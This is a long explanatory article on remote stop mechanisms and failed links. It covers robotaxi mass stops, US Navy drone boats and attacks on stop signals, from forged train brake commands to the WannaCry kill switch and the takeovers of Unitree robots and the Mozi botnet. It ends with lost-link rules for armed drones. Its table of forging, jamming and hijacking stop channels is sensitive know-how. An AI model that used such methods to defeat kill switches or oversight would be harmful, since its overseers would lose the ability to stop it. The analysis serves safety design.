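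FintecDaily (2026) repeats the account of another rider, who saw a message on the car's screen attributing the problem to the driving system and saying help would come in about five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, but the emergency button connected the rider within seconds to an agent, who blamed a network fault and told the rider to get out. According to ifeng Tech (2026), a different rider told reporters that the system hung up each time they pressed the button, and that they called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

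Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that a breakdown in communication with Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. Lu's account fits this, since his car could apparently still drive once somebody responded. But a software fault could also stop many cars at once, because they may all run the same software or receive the same bad data. ifeng Tech describes a cloud system failure but cites only unnamed reports.

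On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating the cause and would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported that by 5 September Baidu still had not disclosed what had triggered the failure or what it had changed. The police statement was preliminary, and "system failure" could mean a broken link, a crashed server or a bug in the cars.

### Two dozen boats adrift

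The US Navy was testing unmanned boats off California in August 2025 when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, failed worldwide. The outage disrupted communications with about two dozen boats and left them bobbing in the water for almost an hour. Reuters based its account on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter (*Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX*, Marine Link, 2026).

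It is unclear whether the boats stopped because of a lost-link routine or because they had no further instructions. Either way, an hour adrift may be acceptable in a test area but would be dangerous in a busy shipping lane.

Even when it was working, Starlink had already struggled to provide a solid connection during April 2025 tests with boats and flying drones, because controlling several machines at once used so much data. A Navy safety report concluded that reliance on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat, so replacing Starlink alone would not have fixed all the problems.

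A test with one boat could easily miss this problem. If a connection can carry video from 20 boats, it works with 15, but with 25 each boat gets too little capacity, and all of them may start to lose pictures or heartbeats together. The fleet overloads its link, much as Waymo's cars overloaded the people who answered them.

Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, thinks relying on Starlink is worth the risk because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. The Pentagon's chief information officer said the department uses several resilient systems for its wider network. A second system would have helped the boats only if they carried the equipment for it and it could handle all of them at once.

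### Why a hundred stopped cars are worse than one

Drivers can usually go around one stopped car, but two stopped side by side can close a street. Suppose a city has 1,000 blocks, each with two lanes in one direction, and cars stop at random. With ten stopped cars, the chance that two of them close a block is about 2 percent. With 100, they close two or three blocks on average. Ten times as many stopped cars close about 110 times as many blocks. Real fleets close more blocks than this because their cars bunch together at places such as dark junctions. Smith noticed in pictures of the San Francisco jams that some robotaxis were blocking others.

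The number of rear-end collisions grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of stopped cars. If each car that stops on a fast road has a 2 percent chance of being hit, one stop will probably be harmless, but 100 stops will lead to two collisions on average. Videos from Wuhan showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars. The California briefing paper cites a study in which 58 percent of the autonomous-car crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. That figure isn't specific to mass stops, but it is consistent with the simulations described earlier, in which a car that braked as soon as it lost its connection was often hit from behind.

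Support staff can handle only so many stopped cars before waiting times rise sharply, and then riders, police and dispatchers start calling too. Retrieval crews also fall behind. Ten crews that each clear two cars an hour need half an hour to clear ten cars but five hours to clear 100, even if they never get stuck in the jam.

An owner cannot judge a fleet by testing one car. A car that stops for two minutes once a month may be acceptable on its own, but if a power cut also stops the cars around it, the stop can last half an hour and block the street to an ambulance.

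### Did the cars do the right thing?

An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily said that something unexpected had probably triggered the Wuhan cars' safety checks, and that they stopped as a precaution, as Waymo's cars had done in San Francisco. This view has some merit, because a car that has lost contact with its server, or cannot detect whether a junction is clear, could kill someone if it carries on. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and a fleet that kept driving with a serious fault might have caused some.

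Critics reply that the cars stopped in the wrong places. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over. Industry analysts told Jiemian that a communication failure should not paralyse a large part of a fleet.

Smith attributes part of the problem to the definition of a minimal risk condition, which a car stopped in the middle of a junction could arguably meet. He has argued for years that SAE International, the engineering body whose automation levels California uses, should set a minimum in its standard for what counts as such a condition.

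Smith's argument could also affect which cars may run without a driver. An SAE level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, whereas a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. He argues that a car may belong at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not. California requires manufacturers to certify that a car is level 4 or 5 before they test it with nobody in the driver's seat.

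He also suspects that the industry handles a surge of help requests badly and treats each car as independent. If car A is stuck behind car B but asked for help first, assistants who answer requests in order will spend a minute on A, which still cannot move. Answering B first would clear the street faster, but the assistants would know to do that only if their software showed them which cars were blocking others.

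Waymo's own explanation partly supports the critics. The company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and says they worked well in smaller outages but that it is now refining them to match its current scale. A check may prevent a crash and takes a few seconds when few cars request one, but it could take half an hour when hundreds do. A car that doesn't account for the queue will request a check either way, which is sensible for one car but bad for the fleet when hundreds do it at once.

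Waymo's main remedy is to tell its cars when there is a regional power cut so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks, so Waymo is accepting a slightly higher risk that a car fails to stop when it should in return for fewer unnecessary stops. The remedy also deals only with power cuts. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were again involved in gridlock on 4 July 2026, during the city's holiday celebrations.

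### China's permit freeze

San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that China had restored its authorisation of robotaxis after suspending it for several months following the Wuhan incidents. Apollo Go, which had halted its whole Wuhan service on 1 April, returned in early August to three districts away from the city centre. FintecDaily found that riders could get a car easily in one of these districts but waited a long time without finding one in another.

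Keeping to quieter roads limits the damage from another mass stop but does not make one less likely. Baidu may also have fixed the underlying fault, but outsiders cannot judge this until somebody publishes the cause.

By October, regulators were granting new permits. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) reports that the carmaker Xpeng is now allowed to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou. A Volkswagen joint venture received a licence to test level 3 cars in Hefei.

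### California's rules of April 2026

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The state had published a first draft in August 2024, long before the blackout, so the rules were not simply a response to it. Some took effect immediately and others were to follow over the next few months, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

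The order has separate rules for testing and commercial service, but both cover the communication link in almost the same words. The manufacturer must certify that a driverless car has a link that lets it request and receive remote support and that reports its location and status. The company must monitor the car and the link continuously, using a redundant communications network. It must also describe what backup measures and driving capabilities remain if the link fails or deteriorates.

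This last requirement makes companies describe how their cars respond to losing contact, but does not specify what that response must be. One company's cars could drive to the kerb, while another's could finish their trips. A redundant network also would not help if the company's server failed.

No strict rule requires a car to get out of the way, either. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how its cars can come to a controlled stop after a driving-system failure that endangers people. The description must include moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes, but only "to the extent practicable". Some flexibility is unavoidable, because an elevated road may have nowhere to pull over. It also means regulators have to judge from each application whether the fallback is good enough.

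The remote assistance rules in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* require a company to explain how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs at any time. Assistants must be trained, hold a valid driver's licence, and be able to stop a car in its current path and keep it there. The rules set no minimum number of assistants per car and no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer. A company could therefore meet these requirements with enough assistants for an ordinary Saturday but too few for a blackout.

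The rules are much stricter about calls from emergency services. From July 2026, someone who knows the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Companies must also give first responders near a car a way to speak to remote staff. If Waymo had met the 30-second limit during the blackout, nobody would have waited 53 minutes on hold. But the person answering still has to get the car moving, and reassigning assistants to the phones may leave more cars waiting.

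Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid the area, though the cars can take longer to leave. In San Francisco, where the cars mostly seem to have stayed connected, such an order might have kept more of them from reaching the fires. If the Wuhan cars really had lost contact with their servers, they could not have received the instruction.

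### What counts as immobilised

According to the briefing paper, the DMV had learned of immobilised cars only from news reports and social media. Companies must now report them every month. The order defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active traffic lane after which a driverless car cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely.

A car that blocks a junction for 40 minutes, receives advice and then drives away does not seem to meet this definition. Of the 1,593 long stops in San Francisco, perhaps only the 63 or so that ended in a manual retrieval would count. This is uncertain because the reporting requirements list a remote assistant's command as one way a car may have been moved. If such stops don't count, the state would miss most of the stops that a backlog causes.

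Each time a car is immobilised, the company must report when and where it stopped, for how long, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or stood on railway tracks. The company must also report whether several of its cars were immobilised at the same time and blocked a lane within 50 metres of one another. That would identify a cluster at one junction, but not 100 cars that stopped on 100 different streets. Officials could still find a scattered stoppage like this by comparing the times in the reports.

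The DMV can also now restrict a company's fleet size, hours, area or types of road. Under the old rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. In 2023, after cars from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, the department had to rely on the company agreeing to halve its fleet. Shrinking a fleet is a sensible remedy for mass stops. In the two-lane block example, halving the stopped cars from 100 to 50 would cut the number of closed blocks by about three-quarters.

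After the gridlock on 4 July, San Francisco's mayor asked the state for tougher standards during major events and emergencies. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. In November, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways because of a series of encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, not because of a mass stop (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

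## How can an attacker turn the stop mechanism against the fleet?

The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan seem to have stopped by accident, but an attacker could also stop a fleet on purpose. Other attackers, such as a thief with a stolen robot, need the machine to keep running after its owner has tried to stop it. The most ambitious attacker takes the controller's place and gives the machines new orders.

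The same attack can have opposite effects on different stop mechanisms.

| Attack | Fleet with only a kill switch | Fleet with only a dead-man timer |
|---|---|---|
| Forge a stop command | Stops the fleet | No effect |
| Forge heartbeats | No effect | Keeps the fleet running |
| Jam the link | Keeps the fleet running, because the owner's stop command can't arrive | Stops the fleet |
| Take over the control channel | The attacker gives the orders | The attacker gives the orders |

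Authenticating each message with a secret key prevents forgery but not jamming. If a fleet is designed to fail inert when it loses its link, an attacker can therefore still stop it by jamming the link, without knowing the key. This is one reason armed forces want drones that depend less on a link.

### A radio signal that stops trains

Polish trains apply their emergency brakes when they receive a signal called radio-stop. On the night of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast it without permission in West Pomerania and delayed more than 20 services. According to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023), railway radios also played the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023) reports nearly 100 trains stopped or delayed in at least four regions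 that weekend.

Nobody had to break into a computer to do this. Niebezpiecznik, a Polish cybersecurity site quoted by Notes from Poland, explained that the signal has no encryption or authentication and that its specification is public. The site called the incidents pranks and objected to the word "cyberattack". A deputy interior minister saw them as an attempt to destabilise the country before October's election. The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* reports that Stanisław Żaryn, a senior security official, alleged sabotage in support of Russia. Because the signal is open, a radio hobbyist and a foreign agent would send the same thing, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

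On the Sunday, police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a police officer. Prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that morning in the north-east. Two days later, more false signals stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions. In another case, ABW's *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* reports that five Polish agencies caught a man as he tried to stop another train.

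The harm was small. The network operator said the 25 trains lost seven minutes each on average and that passengers were never in danger (TVN24, *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*). If each train carried 200 people, the false signals delayed passengers by about 580 hours in total.

### The brake link on American trains

On American freight trains, a small device on the last car radios the brake pressure to the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes when the locomotive sends a command. In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* that an attacker could forge that command, causing a sudden stop or brake failure. Brake failure would be worse because the train might then be unable to stop.

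The link relies on a checksum, a number calculated from the message to reveal accidental errors. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct checksum for a false message, so the checksum protects against noise but not against an attacker. The error checks on a crane operator's handset have the same weakness unless the maker adds a secret key.

CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers it credits, says an attacker could do so cheaply and from far away, and could even shut down the national rail network. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol (*Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*). He thought a widespread attack would be hard without many people spread across the country. His point about scale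 is convincing, since a radio signal reaches only the trains within range, but that limit doesn't protect a single train from a nearby attacker.

The railways have known about the problem since at least 2012, when Smith reported it. He says he later learned that someone else had told the Association of American Railroads (AAR), which maintains the standard, in 2005. According to Smith, the association wanted proof from a real railway, which would have been dangerous to provide, rather than from a laboratory. When the *Boston Review* published an article based on his findings in 2016, the association called it inaccurate.

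The AAR now plans to replace the equipment. *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability* (Stephens, 2025) reports that the association says it is focusing on security as it does so. *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol* (Ondas, 2025) estimates that 70,000 devices need upgrading, although Ondas led the development of the new radio standard and stands to gain from a large programme. The upgrades were due to begin in 2026, but Smith told Cybersecurity Dive that the new systems would not be ready before 2027. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, says no software fix is planned for the existing devices. Until they are replaced, a researcher at the security firm Forescout advises railways to install software that detects messages from outside their trusted network. This could reveal an attack but would not necessarily stop the train from responding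 to it.

### Keeping a machine running

Few published cases show an outsider keeping a machine running after it should have stopped. This is harder to sustain than forcing a stop, because one forged command can stop a train, whereas a thief has to supply every heartbeat or block every stop command for as long as the machine runs. The machine's own users can do this more easily. For example, the Sydney train drivers who probably wedged their pedals with flagsticks needed no technical skill.

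The closest deliberate case involves malicious software. The sides are reversed, since criminals want their programs to keep running and defenders want to stop them. On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking files and demanding a ransom. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

Before locking any files, each copy tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered. If it got an answer, it quit. If it didn't, it locked the files and tried to spread. A robot with a dead-man timer does the opposite, stopping when it receives no signal.

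Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address that afternoon for $10.69, according to PC Gamer's *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there's an internet outage*. He routinely registered such addresses to track infections and did not know this one would stop the program. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he recalls that an employee first told him the registration had caused the program to lock the files. He then ran the program on a test machine with the address reachable, and nothing happened. When he blocked the address, the program locked the machine.

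It is unclear why WannaCry's makers included this check, which let anyone trigger the stop by registering a web address. They may have wanted a way to stop the program if it spread too far. Hutchins thinks it was a clumsy attempt to avoid being studied in researchers' test systems, which often answer every web request, even to addresses that don't exist. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) sets out both theories and adds that somebody was bound to register the address.

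The stop probably spared many organisations. WannaCry infected 37 English health service trusts and locked them out of devices, and 32 of these were in two regions. Health officials told the National Audit Office they believed those regions suffered most because the program reached them before Hutchins registered the address. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) claims that the stop averted 16 million ransoms in two weeks, but the company employed Hutchins and had an interest in reporting a large number. Hutchins warned that the criminals could remove the check and release a new version.

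In an interview quoted in IBTimes UK's *What are the WannaCry hackers doing now?*, Hutchins said that almost as soon as the news broke, someone used a network of hijacked devices to send a flood of traffic to the address that was stopping WannaCry. If the attack had knocked the address offline, copies that were still trying to spread would have received no reply and carried on. The same attack on a delivery company's server would have the opposite effect and stop every robot.

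After the outbreak, PC Gamer reported that WannaCry's kill-switch address was still receiving contacts from about 220,000 internet addresses in 184 countries in a single day, and that an internet outage could revive the program. Defenders had stopped WannaCry only for as long as they could keep a server running, whereas a machine that fails inert would not need a server to keep it stopped.

### Taking command

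An attacker who gains full control of a machine's computer can decide whether the machine stops. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that someone near a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree could take full control of it through the wireless link that owners use to set up its Wi-Fi. The flaw affected two four-legged models and two humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The link was encrypted, but the keys built into the robots were already public.

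The researchers warned that one infected robot could infect others within radio range, without a central server or any action by their owners. This is an unusual common-cause failure because it can spread. It can also spread between models, because Unitree's robots share a base of software, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an official vulnerability record.

The published demonstration only restarted a robot, but Makris said an attacker could also prevent the owner from installing new software. An attacker with full control could switch off a dead-man timer that runs on the robot's own computer. A relay that the computer cannot override might still stop the robot, if the attacker could not also control whatever opens it.

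Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and say it stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, the company said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. In August 2026, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported two more ways to take over a version of the G1 humanoid. By then Unitree had closed a route to other people's robots by repairing the check in its cloud service that ties a robot to its owner's account, but there was still no confirmed software release that fixed either flaw.

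An attacker might also capture a machine by exploiting what it does when it loses its link. In December 2011 Iran obtained an American stealth drone, the RQ-170 Sentinel, apparently intact. An unnamed Iranian engineer claimed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* that his country had hijacked it. As Lawfare summarises his account, Iran cut the drone's communications and then altered its satellite positioning so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. This would be spoofing, which means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. If the account is right, Iran did not need to send the drone a command, because losing the link had already set it to return to base.

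American officials rejected this claim. One called it "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran hijacked spy drone with GPS hack?*, and others blamed a malfunction, though they could not explain how Iran had acquired the drone intact. Some navigation experts thought the method was technically possible but were not confident that Iran had used it, according to Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*. Neither government's account is strong evidence, because Iran had a reason to exaggerate its skill and the United States had a reason to deny it. A malfunction does not easily explain the drone's condition, but that condition does not show how the drone came down. The weakness exists whatever happened in this case, because a drone must know its correct position to fly home.

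An attacker who takes command of a fleet can also shut it down for good. The Record reports that Mozi, a botnet (a fleet of hijacked devices controlled by criminals), infected more than 1.5 million devices such as home routers and cameras from 2019 onwards. In August 2023 its activity collapsed in India and, a week later, in China. The security company ESET found that an update had replaced the program on each device with a version that had lost its networking functions. Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* reports that only a small fraction of the botnet kept working.

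The update that shut down Mozi carried a valid digital signature, so whoever sent it had the right key. The sender makes such a signature with a private key, and the devices check it with a matching public one. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) names two possible instigators, Mozi's creators or the Chinese police, who may have forced the creators to cooperate. China had arrested the creators in 2021. Authentication had kept strangers from sending Mozi a false update, including those trying to protect its victims, whereas a stranger with ten dollars could stop WannaCry.

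Whoever held the same key could have used it to add new functions instead of removing old ones. Anyone who can replace a fleet's software, including its rightful owner, can shut the fleet down, even if nobody designed a kill switch. An AI agent that fetches its instructions from a web address depends in the same way on whoever controls the address.

### Who should be able to send a stop?

A stop signal that needs no authentication is easy to abuse, but anyone can send it in an emergency. A railway worker who sees a lorry stuck on a crossing can stop the approaching trains with the nearest radio. If the signal needs a secret key, the stop can fail because the key has expired, the radio belongs to another department or the server that checks the key is down. Suppose a railway has 100 real emergency stop signals a year and authentication blocks one in 200. The railway would then miss one stop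 every two years on average, and each missed stop could kill people.

The case for strict authentication is strongest where a false stop does the most damage. On these figures, a railway might reasonably tolerate several dozen pranks a year at seven minutes a train. The owner of 1,000 drones that cut their motors on command could not tolerate even one, because a single forged message would drop the whole fleet on anyone below. Robotaxis are in between, since a stopped car is usually harmless but 100 of them can block an ambulance.

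Authentication can also fail to keep attackers out. On 5 April 2026, the control centre of Taiwan's high-speed railway received an alarm that seemed to come from a handheld radio in its maintenance department. The company told Taipei Times (2026) that three trains made emergency stops. A later article in Taipei Times (2026) reports four trains and a 48-minute delay. Investigators say a 23-year-old student sent the alarm from home after copying the settings of the railway's radios.

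The Next Web's *A student with a laptop and a radio stopped four high-speed trains* reports that the Taiwanese railway had not changed its cryptographic keys in 19 years. The seven layers of verification that a legislator said the student had defeated may therefore have been weaker than they sound. The railway may have been worse off than Poland's in one respect, because the alarm appeared to come from a colleague, whereas everybody in the Polish case knew that a radio-stop signal could come from anyone.

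The control centre stopped the trains before questioning the sender, who gave contradictory answers and then broke off contact. Stopping them first was still right, because a train at 300 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in the 30 seconds a short conversation might take, and somebody can check once the train has stopped. Services resumed after 20 minutes of inspections, and the company later established that all its own radios were in place and working.

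### Remedies and their costs

Authenticating messages is the obvious remedy for forgery. Digital signatures suit a fleet better than a shared secret, because a thief who takes a robot apart finds only the public key, which cannot sign a stop command. But a common type of signature adds 64 bytes to every message, too much for the one-byte messages of the US Army's kill switch for drones. Someone also has to replace the keys regularly, protect them from theft and keep them available at all hours. Planning for all this at the start is much cheaper than adding it later, as the American railways are finding with 70,000 devices.

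Another remedy is to separate the authority to stop from the authority to restart. Many people could then stop a machine, but only a few could restart it, after checking the cause. An attacker who stole a stop key could not use it to set the fleet moving. Requiring this check makes the fleet safer after a real fault, but it also makes each false stop last longer, which makes the fleet a more attractive target for anyone who wants to disrupt it. If a company has to send a technician to each of 1,000 delivery robots, and each visit takes 15 minutes, one forged message creates 250 hours of work.

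Designers can also limit how many machines one message can stop. Radio range happened to do this for the trains, but a server that reaches its robots over the internet has no such limit. If the owner divides 1,000 robots into 20 equal groups, each with its own key, a thief with one key can stop only 50 robots. But in a real emergency, the owner has to send 20 commands instead of one. If each has a 1 percent chance of failing, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one group keeps running after the first attempt.

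Separate keys don't help against an attacker who knocks out the server, because the timers in all 20 groups run out together. To limit that damage, each group would also need its own server, and the owner would then have 20 servers to protect instead of one.

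## Why are armed forces making drones less dependent on a link?

While jamming a fleet of delivery robots that fail inert delays deliveries, an enemy has a strong reason to cut an armed fleet's link at the worst possible moment. Every armed drone that then stops as designed is wasted.

*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most need a continuous link to a person. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most become "scrap that falls out of the sky or drifts off course". Each loss also wastes the work of a crew. A typical mission with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

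### Why the link fails near the target

An attack drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers, so its link tends to fail just as the operator is about to strike. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance from its transmitter. If an operator and a jammer 11 kilometres apart transmit at the same power, a drone halfway between them receives both signals equally strongly. One kilometre from the jammer, it receives the jamming 100 times as strongly as the operator's commands. Directional antennas and radios that keep changing frequency reduce the jammer's advantage, but the enemy can respond with a more powerful jammer.

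A drone can also lose its link without any jamming when it flies low or dives. Over flat ground, a drone at 100 metres has a clear line to a ground-level antenna up to about 36 kilometres away. At five metres the limit is about eight kilometres, and a hill or a row of buildings can block the signal much sooner.

Jamming raises the number of drones an army needs for each hit. Suppose half of the drones that keep their link hit their targets. Without jamming, the army needs two drones for each hit. If jamming stops 60 percent of the drones on the way, the army needs five, and if jamming stops 90 percent, it needs 20.

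Now suppose software can finish an attack after the link fails, if the operator has already chosen the target. Of 100 drones, 40 keep their link and score 20 hits. Of the 60 that lose it, 45 do so after the operator has chosen a target, and the software hits with a third of those. That adds 15 hits, so even though the software aims worse than a person, the army needs about three drones for each hit instead of five.

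Russia and Ukraine use enough drones for small improvements to matter. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands a month, so saving one in 100 would save thousands. In October 2025, Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in its air campaign against Ukrainian cities. These figures count missions and launches, not how many drones jamming stopped or how many hit their targets, so they cannot show how much an army gains by depending less on a link.

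### Fibre, maps and automatic aim

Some drones avoid radio jamming by unwinding a thin glass fibre behind them as they fly. The fibre carries video to the operator and commands back as pulses of light. The operator keeps control until impact and can still call off the attack. However, the spool adds weight, the fibre's length limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break. A break cuts the operator's link, so the designer still has to decide what the drone does next.

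A second approach is to let the drone navigate by itself. Jamming can block satellite navigation as well as the operator's commands, so some drones carry a camera and compare the ground below with stored images. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) describes this method in Russia's V2U attack drone. The method works best where the ground looks distinctive and still resembles the stored images, so fog, snow or heavy bombardment could make it less reliable. The drone can reach the right area without a link, but a person or software still has to choose what to hit.

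A third is to automate only the final approach. The operator picks a target on the screen while the link works, and the software keeps the target in view and steers towards it. If the link fails 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, the software has to steer on its own for 20 seconds. A five-second timeout would stop the drone 375 metres short. But someone walking at an ordinary pace can cover about 30 metres in those 20 seconds and may come within range of the explosion, and the operator can no longer call the drone off.

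It is less clear how far either side has gone beyond this. Bondar and Mande write that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning a route to choosing how to strike. They think Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Their earlier claim that nobody has fielded such a drone seems more careful, because it sets out what full autonomy would require.

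### Locking the weapon but not the aircraft

A designer can make an armed drone lock its weapon and fly home when it loses its link, so that the weapon is inert but the drone doesn't fall on anyone. This answers Robin Murphy's point that cutting the link to a drone designed not to fall may not stop its attack.

The lock could engage by default, like a spring-loaded brake. The firing circuit would need both power and a fresh permission from the operator. If either were missing, a relay would hold the circuit open so the weapon could not fire. The lock should also stay engaged if the signal returns briefly, so that the weapon does not rearm while the drone is over its own side's troops.

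| Response to a lost link | Vehicle | Weapon | What a jammer achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | Lands or crashes | Locked | Saves the target and destroys or strands the drone |
| Lock the weapon only | Flies home | Locked | Saves the target, but the drone can return another day |
| Finish an attack already ordered | Continues to the target | Live for that target | Little, unless the link fails before the operator chooses |
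| Look for new targets | Continues searching | Live | Nothing by cutting the link |

Locking the weapon only partly solves the military problem, because it saves the drone but the attack still fails. A lock is much less useful on a drone designed to crash into its target, because the aircraft is the weapon and often lacks the battery to return. The lock can still keep the warhead from exploding on impact, but that leaves a dud for someone to clear, as an expired mine does, and the enemy may recover a nearly intact drone.

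### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), distinguished between the last two rows of the table. "Semi-autonomous" weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned vehicle, the directive required its designers to ensure that it would not select and attack new targets "in the event of degraded or lost communications". It could still finish an attack on a target the operator had already selected.

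The department could still develop a weapon that fell outside the rule if three senior officials approved it before formal development and again before fielding.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) drops the clause on lost communications. Instead, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review only if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone built to look for new targets after losing its link would have such a mode, so it would need the review.

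The review covers drones that look for a type of object as well as those that choose targets freely. An operator can select a particular formation of tanks, but under the directive a general class of targets, or even one model of tank, does not count as a selected group. A drone that steers itself towards a target a person has chosen is still semi-autonomous. The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually by wire, and this exclusion probably covers a fibre-optic attack drone that a person steers all the way.

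Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, treats the new wording as a clarification. He explains in *NOTEWORTHY* that any weapon with an autonomous mode must now go through the review (Scharre, 2023). Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, called the whole revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

They are largely right about deliberate designs, since both versions require senior officials to review a drone that is meant to find its own targets. Losing the old clause matters more for faults, because it required engineers to show what a semi-autonomous weapon would do when its link dropped. The new test depends on what the weapon's makers intend, so a drone that picks new targets because of a bug is covered only by general requirements for testing and for minimising failures.

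The 2023 text lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but adds that minimising failure does not mean cutting the risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". The department therefore accepts some risk of a wrong attack so that its weapons still work under jamming.

The directive does require a weapon to end some attacks by itself. The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, or else end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone with no link cannot get that input, so it must stop attacking when it reaches the limits. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the added limit on area that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography".

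This works like an expiring permission. The time limit is more dependable than the position limit because it does not rely on satellite signals, while a position limit could fail if an enemy gave the drone a false location. A drone that flies at 25 metres a second and has 20 minutes to attack can travel at most 30 kilometres in still air before its time runs out.

The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". It also repeats the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Neither provision specifies how an operator should do this when the enemy is jamming the link.

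The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises this loophole, and also objects that tests now have to give only "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, whereas the old text required them to "ensure" that it worked as intended. It cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. A provision of the 2026 defence act requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver (reproduced in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws).

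The rules described here may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to them within 90 days and a yearly review after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* confirms that the 2023 version was still the latest when the president gave the order. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new text.

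### A kill switch on a jammed link

A software kill switch works only if a link can carry the command and the machine still obeys it. The US Army's separate kill switch for drones addresses the risk that the machine stops obeying, but not the risk that the link fails.

A person standing next to a weapon can shut it down without the link or the software. The 2012 directive exempted supervised autonomous weapons, such as guns and missiles that shoot down incoming rockets, from the senior review only if they defended a base or vehicle with people in it. Scharre explains that this rule kept people close enough to shut a weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned.

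The 2023 version relaxed this by allowing a supervised weapon to defend a base from somewhere else, or to defend an uncrewed vehicle, without the senior review. Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, which the department could now put on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. The operator of such a weapon might be able to stop it only over a link.

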